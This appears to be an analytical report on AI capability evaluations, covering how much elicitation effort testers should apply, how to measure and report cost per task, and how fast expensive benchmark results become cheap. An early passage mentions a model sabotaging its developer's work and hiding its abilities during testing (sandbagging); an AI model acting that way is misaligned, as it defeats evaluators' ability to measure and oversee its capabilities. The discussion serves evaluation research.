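Ruling out a capability has become harder for Anthropic too. In February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that the decision required more subjective judgment than it wanted.

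### A misuser's effort or the best possible effort?

Anthropic's 2024 wording required evaluators to match the effort of a likely adversary, while the EU Code requires them to match both that and the state of the art in elicitation. These levels of effort can differ greatly. A lone criminal might try a few prompts, whereas a specialist team could spend months on fine-tuning and custom tools.

Matching the effort of likely misusers keeps testing affordable and answers the question a safety planner usually has, but it requires guessing who those misusers are. For novel biological and chemical weapons, the misuser in Anthropic's current policy is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A tester with a few days and a standard scaffold would fall well short of that. METR adds that the users of a widely available model will try many approaches. Once one of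 them finds a trick that works, others can copy it, so the relevant effort may be that of the most skilled user instead of a typical one.

The standard also fails when the danger comes from the model itself. If a model sabotages its developer's work, there is no human misuser whose budget a tester could match. The model might also hide its ability during the test (sandbagging), so methods to counter this matter more than an estimate of a criminal's resources.

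Testers who aim for the best achievable score don't have to guess about adversaries, but they have no clear point at which to stop. Another team might always find a better method in its next hundred ideas, and METR doesn't ask testers to rule that out. Even the best effort possible today leaves out techniques that will be developed next year. Very thorough tests also take time away from frequent ones. Anthropic found that testing every three months led to rushed elicitation, and extended the interval to six months. Heavy fine-tuning can also teach a model a skill it never had, and then the score reflects the tester's training data as much as the original model.

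Evaluators should try harder when the developer won't be able to withdraw the model later. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them, and anyone can fine-tune the model for years. That justifies elicitation close to the best achievable, plus a generous safety margin. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can test it again when better techniques appear and restrict access if necessary. It may then be enough to match the elicitation that the most capable likely misuser could manage, provided that the weights are secure and the developer repeats the tests.

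Testers with enough resources have a good reason to start with the strongest elicitation, because if the model still fails, people with fewer resources are unlikely to get it to succeed.

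## How should cost per task be measured and reported?

The strongest elicitation shows what a model can do, but readers need to know what it cost to judge who else could get the same result. Testers can calculate that cost in several ways, and their choice can determine whether a system looks cheaper than a person.

### Two systems and a person

Suppose a company has 100 tasks. System A solves 40% of them and costs $2 per task, while system B solves 60% and costs $30 per task. A person would do any of the tasks correctly for $100.

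The cost per task is total spending divided by the number of tasks attempted, including failures. The cost per solved task is the same total divided by the number of tasks solved. If c is the cost per task and p is the share solved,

cost per solved task = c / p

This comes to $5 for A and $50 for B, so both look like bargains compared to the person. But A already provides 40 solutions for $200. Switching to B costs another $2,800 and provides 20 more solutions, so each of those costs $140, which is more than the person charges. This is the marginal cost per additional solved task:

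marginal cost = (B's cost per task − A's cost per task) / (B's share solved − A's share solved)

If the company can tell which of A's answers are wrong, it can do better by running A on all 100 tasks and B only on the 60 that A fails. That costs $200 + $1,800 = $2,000, or $20 per task. If B solves everything that A solves, the 20 extra solutions now cost $90 each, which makes B slightly cheaper than the person.

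The $90 figure holds only if B costs as much on easy tasks as on hard ones, which is unlikely. If B spends only $10 on each of the 40 tasks that A can solve, it must spend about $43 on each of the others to average $30. The extra solutions then cost $130 each, and the person is again the cheaper option.

If the company needs all 100 tasks done, the person has to do whatever the systems can't. These are the totals if B costs $30 on every task:

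| Procedure | AI | Person | Total | Total if checking an AI answer costs $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| A, then the person | $200 | $6,000 | $6,200 | $7,200 |
| B, then the person | $3,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| A, then B, then the person | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $7,600 |

Using only B before the person costs more than using only A, even though B has the higher score. Using all three is cheapest if checking is free, but at $10 per check, leaving B out is cheaper because B's 60 answers need checking too.

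Some tasks are worth less than $100 to the company, which would rather leave them undone. If a solved task is worth V dollars and a wrong answer does no harm, the best system has the highest V × p − c, where p is the chance of solving the task and c is the cost of trying. A and B tie when V is $140, the marginal cost of each extra task B solves, and B is better above that. METR describes a general version of this calculation, which compares systems with each at its best level of spending.

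### The cost-performance frontier

A buyer with dozens of systems to choose from can start by discarding any that another system matches or beats for less money. The remaining systems form the cost-performance frontier. A and B are both on it until someone combines them. The combination solves as many tasks as B for $20 instead of $30, so B is no longer on the frontier.

Buyers can also divide their tasks between systems at random. Sending half the tasks to A and half to B would solve 50% of them at $16 per task. A third system that solved 45% at $20 per task would be worse than this split, although neither A nor B alone beats it on both score and price. Researchers therefore often draw the frontier with straight lines between the best systems.

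Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) used such a chart in *AI Agents That Matter* to re-examine three elaborate coding agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion. The agents debugged their programs, explored alternatives or reflected on their errors, and had some of the best scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The researchers compared them with very simple methods. One of these, "warming", reran the model with more randomness each time its program failed the example tests, up to five times.

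Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Another simple method, "escalation", worked like the combination of A and B, starting with a cheap model and moving to more expensive ones only when a program failed the tests. Escalation was more accurate than a version of LDB built on GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much.

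None of the papers that introduced the three agents presented cost as a main result, so readers credited planning and reflection for gains that might have come from trying again. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that planning and reflection might help on problems harder than HumanEval's. The simple methods also relied on example tests to detect failures, and many real tasks don't have such tests.

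### What did the Holistic Agent Leaderboard find?

A year later, much of the same team extended this approach to agents in general. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. Shared software logged every model call and its cost, and ran the tests on hundreds of machines in parallel, which cut testing time from weeks to hours.

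Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model run, was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost less than a hundredth as much per token, was on it for seven. A model can be on the frontier because it is very cheap, so this doesn't mean Gemini 2.0 Flash was good at most of the tasks. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of GPT-5's cost.

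More reasoning often added nothing to the score. The researchers compared lower and higher reasoning settings for four models, across 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them, the higher setting gave the same or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract overstates this by saying that accuracy fell in the majority of runs, since the 21 include ties. For Anthropic's models, the higher setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The result is good evidence that buyers shouldn't assume a higher setting is worth the money, but it provides little evidence about runs with millions of tokens.

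Costs varied widely between agents with similar scores. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, one agent cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the difference in cost to the scaffold, but the model could explain some of it, because the first agent used GPT-5 and the second used Claude Sonnet 4.

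The frontier also depends on the unit of cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars, because it used few tokens for what it achieved but each token was expensive. In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues recommended dollars for people choosing a product, and a steadier measure such as computation for researchers comparing designs. They also asked testers to publish token counts alongside dollar costs, so anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change.

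### Paying until an answer is right

Two systems can have the same cost per solved task on a benchmark but differ in how many tasks they could solve with more attempts. Suppose system A attempts 100 tasks at $2 each and solves 40, which works out to $5 per solved task. If it solves the same 40 every time and never solves the other 60, solving any of those 40 costs $2, and more attempts won't solve the rest. If it instead has a 40% chance on every task, repeated attempts will eventually solve them all, at an average of $5 each.

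Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, capture this difference by calculating the cost separately for each problem. If a model m costs C on average for one attempt at problem p, and has probability R of getting it right, it needs 1/R attempts on average before it succeeds. The cost-of-pass is therefore

v(m, p) = C / R

and it is infinite if the model never succeeds. The researchers then compare every available model with a human expert and take the cheapest option for each problem. With A and the $100 person, the average cost is $5 if A has a 40% chance on every task. If A can solve only 40 of them, it is 0.4 × $2 + 0.6 × $100 = $60.80.

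Erol and colleagues applied this to ten models from 2024 and early 2025. Reasoning models were worth their higher price on hard problems. AIME competition mathematics problems cost an average of $2.03 each with o3-mini and an expert available, compared with $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and an expert. On two-digit addition, where every kind of model did well, o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small Llama-3.1-8B.

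They also found that majority voting among three or four answers saved no money on any of their six datasets. Their measure makes this result nearly inevitable. Three votes cost three times as much as one, so voting lowers the cost-of-pass only if it more than triples the chance of being right, which is impossible if that chance is already above a third.

The measure assumes that someone can recognize a right answer and stop paying for attempts. A buyer who can't check answers can't retry until one is right, and may reasonably pay three times as much to raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. The combined human and AI figure also assumes that the buyer knows in advance which problems A can't solve. Trying A on every problem first would raise the cost from $60.80 to $62, plus the cost of checking.

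### Costs beside scores in 2026

Testers now often publish a cost with a score. On ARC-AGI-2, *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports 77.1% at $0.96 per task for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 69.2% at $3.47 for Claude Opus 4.6. Dividing cost by score gives about $1.25 and $5.01 per solved task. Gemini scored higher and cost less, so a buyer interested only in these puzzles did not have to trade accuracy for cost.

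Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. In June 2026, it began publishing a cost per task for every model, calculated by dividing the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks. In November, it reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. The score alone would have made the newer model look like a very small improvement.

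Larger gaps in price are common. The programmer Simon Willison describes an Artificial Analysis chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 at roughly $0.028 per task. The models that beat it cost between $0.40 and $3, or about 14 to 100 times as much. Whether their higher scores justify the extra cost depends on the work. The index can't settle this, because a score of 50 doesn't mean that a model solved half the tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares models' work in pairs for one part of the index. Dividing the cost per task by the index score therefore wouldn't give a cost per solved task.

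By August, Artificial Analysis was describing its cost figure as a weighted average. Weighting can change the result a great deal. Suppose an index contains 900 short questions at $0.01 each and 100 agent tasks at $2 each. The simple average is about $0.21 per task, but if each group counts for half, the average is about $1. Both figures are legitimate, but they can't be compared with each other.

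### Why can the reported cost be wrong?

The published price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because models use very different numbers of tokens. Developers of reasoning models usually charge for the reasoning but may show the customer only a summary of it. At $10 per million output tokens, an answer of 2,000 tokens costs $0.02. If the model first writes 30,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the answer costs $0.32. A tester who estimates the cost from the visible text would underestimate it by a factor of 16.

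Caching can cause an error in the other direction. Many developers offer a large discount on text that their servers have recently processed. This discount covers most of what an agent reads as it goes back over its record. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens at each of 50 steps, only 100,000 of the 2.55 million tokens it reads are new. At $2 per million tokens, the reading would cost $5.10 without the discount, but $0.69 with a 90% discount on reread text. Artificial Analysis began to include cached tokens in its costs in June 2026, so its earlier figures may not be comparable.

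A benchmark can also make a task cheaper than it would be in practice. NovelQA, a set of questions about whole novels, lets a model read each novel once and answer all the questions about it together. Most people ask one question at a time, so without caching the model would have to reread the novel for each. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared giving a model the whole novel with retrieving only the relevant passages. Retrieval cost half as much under NovelQA's rules, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions came one by one.

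Even with a correct token count, testers can calculate only what a customer would pay. The developer's own cost may be lower because the price includes a profit, or higher because the developer is subsidizing its customers. Prices can also change after a model's release, as when OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%. An unreleased model may have no price, so testers have to use a similar model's price.

An average can hide how much costs vary between tasks. If 95 of 100 tasks cost $1 each and the other five cost $200 each, the average is $10.95 and the median is $1. A random sample of 20 of these tasks would miss all five expensive ones about a third of the time, giving an average of $1. A buyer needs the average to plan a budget, the median to see what a typical task costs, and the costs of the most expensive runs to estimate how much a spending limit might save.

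Most published costs also leave out the people who built the scaffold. If that work costs F dollars and the system then costs v dollars per task to run, the full cost per task over n tasks is

v + F / n

If engineering costs $5,000 and each task costs $2 to run, the full cost per task is $52 over 100 tasks and $2.50 over 10,000. Spending more on design can reduce the running cost. Kapoor and colleagues searched for shorter prompts for questions that require several Wikipedia articles to answer. This cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B at about the same accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks.

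Agents can spend money on things other than tokens. METR (2026) let agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, with continuous access to powerful computers for their experiments. These experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have understated the cost by a factor of roughly 3 to 10.

### Are agents cheaper than people?

Comparisons with people often use one average price for human work, as the A and B example did. This is misleading if the system solves mostly the tasks that people find easy. Suppose the 40 tasks that A can solve would cost $10 each if a person did them, and the other 60 would cost $160 each. The average is still $100. But A now replaces only $400 of human work at a cost of $200, so it saves the company $200 rather than the $3,800 that the flat price suggested. B becomes the better choice, because each of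 its extra solutions costs $140 and replaces $160 of human work.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared costs per hour of human work instead of using a flat price. He divided the cost of reaching a model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) by that length. If reaching a two-hour horizon costs $20, the agent's hourly cost is $10.

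He took the costs from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with spending. The same chart lists human labor at about $120 an hour. At the most economical point on each model's curve, the cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. Costs rose steeply as models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. An agent at its 50% horizon fails half the time, so the cost per successful hour is about twice as high.

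Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend would partly reflect growing spending, and agents would become practical later than the trend suggests. Ord cautioned that the chart covers few models, and that the highest costs were for OpenAI models whose prices METR had only estimated, based on o1.

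Ord had first asked METR for the total cost of its tests. METR explained that the total would mislead him, because it keeps running a model until the score has clearly levelled off. Some runs stop soon after that point, while others cost many times more than they needed to. Running models this long is sensible for finding their best scores, but it means the total can be much higher than the cost of reaching those scores.

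Critics disputed what Ord's figures show. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks take more computation, just as they take more human time. An agent that goes from one-hour tasks at $5 to eight-hour tasks at $40 spends eight times as much per task but is no less competitive with people. Epoch AI adds that Ord considered only models that were the best available when released, so his analysis leaves out how quickly the same performance gets cheaper.

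A more serious problem is that the costs on METR's chart are spending limits applied to every task, and most tasks cost much less. A model's horizon depends on its results at all task lengths, including a few successes on very long tasks, so the limit has to be high enough to cover those. Ord then divides that limit by a much shorter horizon, which gives a rate that is too high for a typical task.

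A detailed analysis of METR's data, linked from Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, found that GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of only $1.29, but the spending limit had to exceed $10 before the model's horizon reached that range. For leading models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a human would, and that share showed no upward trend. Successful runs may be cheaper than failed ones, so the full cost is probably above 3%. Even so, Ord's method clearly overstates what agents cost on typical tasks, and the evidence that their hourly costs are rising is weak.

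Time horizons treat a task as either solved or not. For work that can always be improved, METR proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents usually make quick progress and then stall, while people keep making progress, so the agent is better value only below this budget.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave agents over $10,000 each, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR retested their programs. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure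 horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300.

The human cost is very uncertain, and METR thinks a better harness would have made the agents much cheaper, though probably not more successful. The test didn't include people working with agents, which is how most companies would use them, or newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which came out too late. If an agent beats people at every budget, the two curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR suggests dividing the human cost of reaching a given score by the agent's cost, which still works in that case.

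### What should a tester report?

The total spending, the number of tasks and the number solved are enough to calculate the cost per task and per solved task, and anyone with the same figures for a second system can calculate the marginal cost. To avoid the other errors, a tester should also publish details of what the money bought. Besides the model, prompt, scaffold and number of attempts, a report should include at least:

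- the total cost, the number of tasks attempted and the number solved, with failed and repeated runs included
- the average and median cost per task, the cost of the most expensive runs, and any limit on spending
- the number of new input, cached input and output tokens, including hidden reasoning, with the prices used and their date
- the cost of everything else the system used, such as experiments, paid tools and models that chose among its answers
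- the hours people spent building or adjusting the scaffold for this benchmark
- the score at several levels of spending, and the score and cost of a simple alternative such as rerunning a cheaper model
- for a comparison with people, their pay, time and success rate on each task, and the cost of checking the system's answers.

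## How fast does an expensive result become cheap?

Any cost per task goes out of date, usually because someone releases a cheaper model that does just as well. If a result costs C₀ today, and the price of the same result falls by a factor of r every year, the time until it costs C₁ is

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(r)

Getting from $1,000 per task to $10 takes about 4.2 years if the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, 2 years if the factor is 10, and 1.2 years if it is 50. Published estimates of the yearly factor cover that whole range and go well beyond it, so the answer depends mostly on which estimate applies.

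### The price of a token and the price of a result

Developers quote prices per token, but what a buyer pays for a result also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens at $10 per million and costs $1. A year later, tokens cost $5 per million. If a new model can do the task with 20,000 tokens, the price of the task has fallen tenfold, to $0.10, although the price of a token has only halved. If the new model uses 300,000 tokens instead, the task costs $1.50.

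*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices fell more slowly within each class of model, halving every 1.10 years for economy models (r ≈ 1.9) and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones (r ≈ 1.6). The 600-fold figure presumably also reflects the arrival of new, cheaper classes.

The price of a fixed score can fall faster than this for several reasons. Hardware improves, but fairly slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the cost of the same computing performance falls by 30% each year, a factor of about 1.4.

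Smaller models have also caught up with older, larger ones. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In Epoch AI's price data, a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters scored 64% in September 2024 at $0.08 per million tokens.

Small models became this good partly because developers spent more on training them. A developer can train a small model on far more text than would make sense if training were the only expense, or train it on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute cuts the compute needed to run the model by about a factor of 10. Some of the fall in running costs is therefore expense that developers have moved to training.

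Newer models can also reach the same score with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites an Epoch AI example in which o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million.

Finally, competition reduces profits. The investment firm a16z pointed out in 2024 that rival companies can all host the same open model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of running it.

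### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) picks a score that some model has reached, finds the cheapest model at each later date that scores at least as well, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price. For example, GPT-4 scored about 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12. Those two prices alone imply that the price fell about 26-fold a year, while the line through all the intermediate models gives 40-fold.

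Epoch AI found values of r from 9 to 900, with a median of 50, across six benchmarks and many target scores. The highest values come from short periods. In one of the fastest trends, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, the price fell about 60-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12. It would have to keep falling at the same pace for another five months to fall several hundredfold in a year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines may not last.

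These are prices per token, and Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they write so many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues instead estimated what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025, and fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(s / (1 − s)) for a score s, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a constant score, so r = e^(−β₂). For models on the cost-performance frontier, they found:

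| Benchmark | r, all models | 90% interval | r, open models only | r, open models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME practice exams (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues interpret the last column as algorithmic progress, including better training data and distillation. They attribute the difference between all models and open models at least partly to competition. On the mathematics exams, that difference is a factor of 2.5, so shrinking profits may have mattered a lot there. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the GPQA figure of 3.2 half the weight in its own estimate of efficiency progress.

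Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figure of 5 to 12 is so far below Epoch AI's median of 50: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, they start later, and they have many more models. The later start is a doubtful explanation, because Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024, and its median rose from 50 to 200 when it removed the earlier data. Epoch AI also checked six trends using the cost of whole evaluations. Those costs fell about as fast as token prices, but this check also excluded reasoning models.

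Another likely reason is that the two studies follow different scores. Epoch AI starts a new trend whenever a model sets a record, while Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate averages over strong and weak models. When they split the GPQA results by score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. An expensive new record is more like the highest-scoring group, so its price may fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

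### ARC-AGI-1 since the o3 preview

The best-known expensive result is the December 2024 score of OpenAI's o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a test on 100 unpublished puzzles, with either 6 or 1,024 samples per puzzle.

Nobody could buy the preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its price. Gülen (2025) reported that the estimate for the 1,024-sample run had risen from about $3,000 per task to about $30,000, because ARC Prize now considered the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, a better guide. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which brought the figure to $4,560. The run itself was the same throughout. (One row of ARC Prize's table still seems to use the old price. It gives $167 per task for a run on public puzzles that would cost about $22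 at $80 per million tokens.)

Later ARC Prize results come from ARC Prize's June 2025 comparison of reasoning models, a forum post called *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
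| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| June 2025 | o3 as released, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| by February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| by February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| about June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |

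GPT-5.2 Pro beat the o3 preview's best score a year later for about 1/390 of the price. Six months after that, Opus 4.8 matched the preview's best score for about 1/6,800 of the preview's price. Using ARC Prize's earlier estimates of the preview's price, that fraction would be about 1/4,500 or 1/45,000. The price fell more slowly for the score from the cheaper of the two preview runs, which Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched eleven months later for about a fiftieth of the price. The released o3 doesn't count as a price cut, because it was a different model with a much lower score.

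Small differences between these scores mean little, because a score of 87.5% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 3 points. The test can't reliably distinguish the preview from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.2 Pro.

Vahdati and colleagues argue that the 390-fold fall mostly reflects fewer parallel samples rather than more efficient reasoning. The starting price was certainly inflated, because OpenAI spent about 175 times as much to gain the last 12 points. But running the preview with fewer samples would have produced 75.7%, not the 90.5% that GPT-5.2 Pro scored. If GPT-5.2 Pro needed fewer samples, presumably each of its attempts was better, which is a real improvement. The distinction doesn't matter to a buyer, who pays less either way.

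ARC Prize noted in December 2024 that it could pay a person about $5 to solve one of these puzzles, and predicted that models would soon compete with that. Within a year, Gemini 3 Pro solved three quarters of them for a tenth of that price. The cost has probably fallen further since the last row of the table. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed scores of 98.5% for the best models and 89.0% for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

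### How far can these rates be extrapolated?

The choice of estimate changes the waiting time from months to years:

| What the rate describes | r | Time from $1,000 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from economy models (Du) | 1.9 | 7.3 years |
| Algorithmic progress only, GPQA Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2 | 3.9 years |
| SWE-bench Verified (Gundlach and colleagues) | 4.7 | 3.0 years |
| AIME practice exams (Gundlach and colleagues) | 11.7 | 1.9 years |
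| Highest scores on GPQA Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 31 | 1.3 years |
| Median of all trends (Epoch AI) | 50 | 1.2 years |
| ARC-AGI-1, o3 preview to GPT-5.2 Pro | 390 | 9 months |

Even a correct rate of price decline describes only the past. Prices also fall in steps, when new models come out, so a result can stay expensive for months and then suddenly become cheap.

A shortage of chips could raise the price of computation. A one-time increase by a factor of k adds ln(k)/ln(r) years to the wait, so if prices doubled, the wait would grow by about four months at r = 10 and about eight months at r = 3. The delay would be the same if developers who had been selling below cost doubled their prices to stop losing money. A shortage that stopped the yearly fall in hardware prices would lengthen the wait more, because it would lower r. For open models on GPQA Diamond, r would drop from 4.6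 to 3.2, and the wait would grow from 3.0 years to 3.9.

Competition can't lower prices forever either. If half of a price is profit, competition can halve the price, but any further cut has to come from lower costs. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking profits explained the declines it measured. If shrinking profits did contribute, as the mathematics results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest, that part of the decline can't continue indefinitely. a16z also warned in 2024 that the decline might slow, because it was unclear how much further some technical methods could go.

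Rising token use matters most to people who want the best available model rather than a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as older scores became cheaper to match. On GPQA Diamond, models on the frontier improved only about half as fast when the researchers held cost constant. Today's $1,000 result will probably cost $10 eventually, but by then there may well be a better one that costs $1,000 or more.

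A benchmark result can also become cheap because developers have trained models for the benchmark. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the puzzles' colors correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, so its training had evidently included a lot of ARC data. The official test puzzles are unpublished, but they resemble the public ones closely enough for such training to help. Chollet and colleagues believe that this is now inflating scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose, but can't tell by how much. The problem also affects the starting point, the o3 preview, which OpenAI had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles.

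If training on similar puzzles explains much of the price decline, then a company with a new kind of problem shouldn't expect its own costs to fall as fast. The best way to check this explanation is to track the price of solving tasks that no developer could have prepared for. That is difficult over several years, because developers can soon prepare for any new benchmark.

### Have long, difficult tasks become cheap too?

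The fastest price declines come from short questions and puzzles. For software repair, Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate is that prices fall 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on 13 data points and its interval includes a price increase. At the fast end of that interval, a $1,000 result would fall to $10 in 1.3 years; at the slow end, it never would.

More recent comparisons suggest that agents are getting cheaper, but they are between rival products and don't track one price over time. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 11.4 points on a test of long professional workflows, at about a quarter of the estimated cost. In September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis figures that Willison quotes, GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5 on coding-agent tasks for less than half the price. But Astra at maximum effort cost about as much as Sol had two months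 earlier and scored only 2 points higher.

ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead of single puzzles, is a useful comparison because the same organization runs it. These are some of ARC Prize's results from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
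| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

The last three models all match or beat the o3 preview's best score on ARC-AGI-1, yet they can barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3. Some of that failure may be due to the harness, which held back GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Even so, a model can clearly make an old result cheap without making the next one cheap. The first near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came only in September, which is too recent to establish a price trend. Better software can lower the price immediately. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness on the games it solved in both.

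For long tasks, an r of 3 to 10 therefore seems a safer assumption than 50. The difference is large even for results that are already affordable. The cost of rebuilding a bioinformatics toolkit in Epoch AI's MirrorCode tests, $251, would fall to $10 in about two years at r = 5, but in ten months at r = 50.

Some long tasks will get cheaper much more slowly, because tokens are a small part of their cost. In METR's tests of agents that tried to speed up the training of a language model, experiments on powerful computers made up most of the bill. Suppose such a run costs $1,000, of which $800 pays for experiments and $200 for tokens. If the token bill falls tenfold each year and better hardware makes the experiments 30% cheaper each year, the run would cost $580 after one year and $394 after two. The cost would take about 12 years to fall to $10, unless agents learn to get the same result with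 fewer or smaller experiments.

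## Should an expensive or specially engineered result trigger action?

When a model first does something worrying at $1,000 per task, nobody can be sure how fast the price will fall. A company or government can respond while few people can repeat the result, or wait until many can, which may be too late. The response could be as cheap as asking two analysts to draft a plan, or as expensive as replacing the encryption in a national payment system.

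### The case for acting early

The case for acting on the first result is that it proves the capability exists, the price will probably fall, some people can pay that price today, and defenses take a long time to build.

A fairly graded success proves that the system can solve the tasks in the test, but it proves less about the ability that worries the planner. Solving colored-grid puzzles is harmless in itself, but the o3 preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 mattered as a sign that models could work out unfamiliar rules. François Chollet, who wrote up the result for ARC Prize, argued that extra compute alone didn't explain it, because it would not have taken GPT-4 that far. But he also mentioned that a large collection of low-compute programs from the puzzle competition could jointly score 81% on a private set. Their designers had built them for these puzzles, so a high score evidently didn't require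 a general ability.

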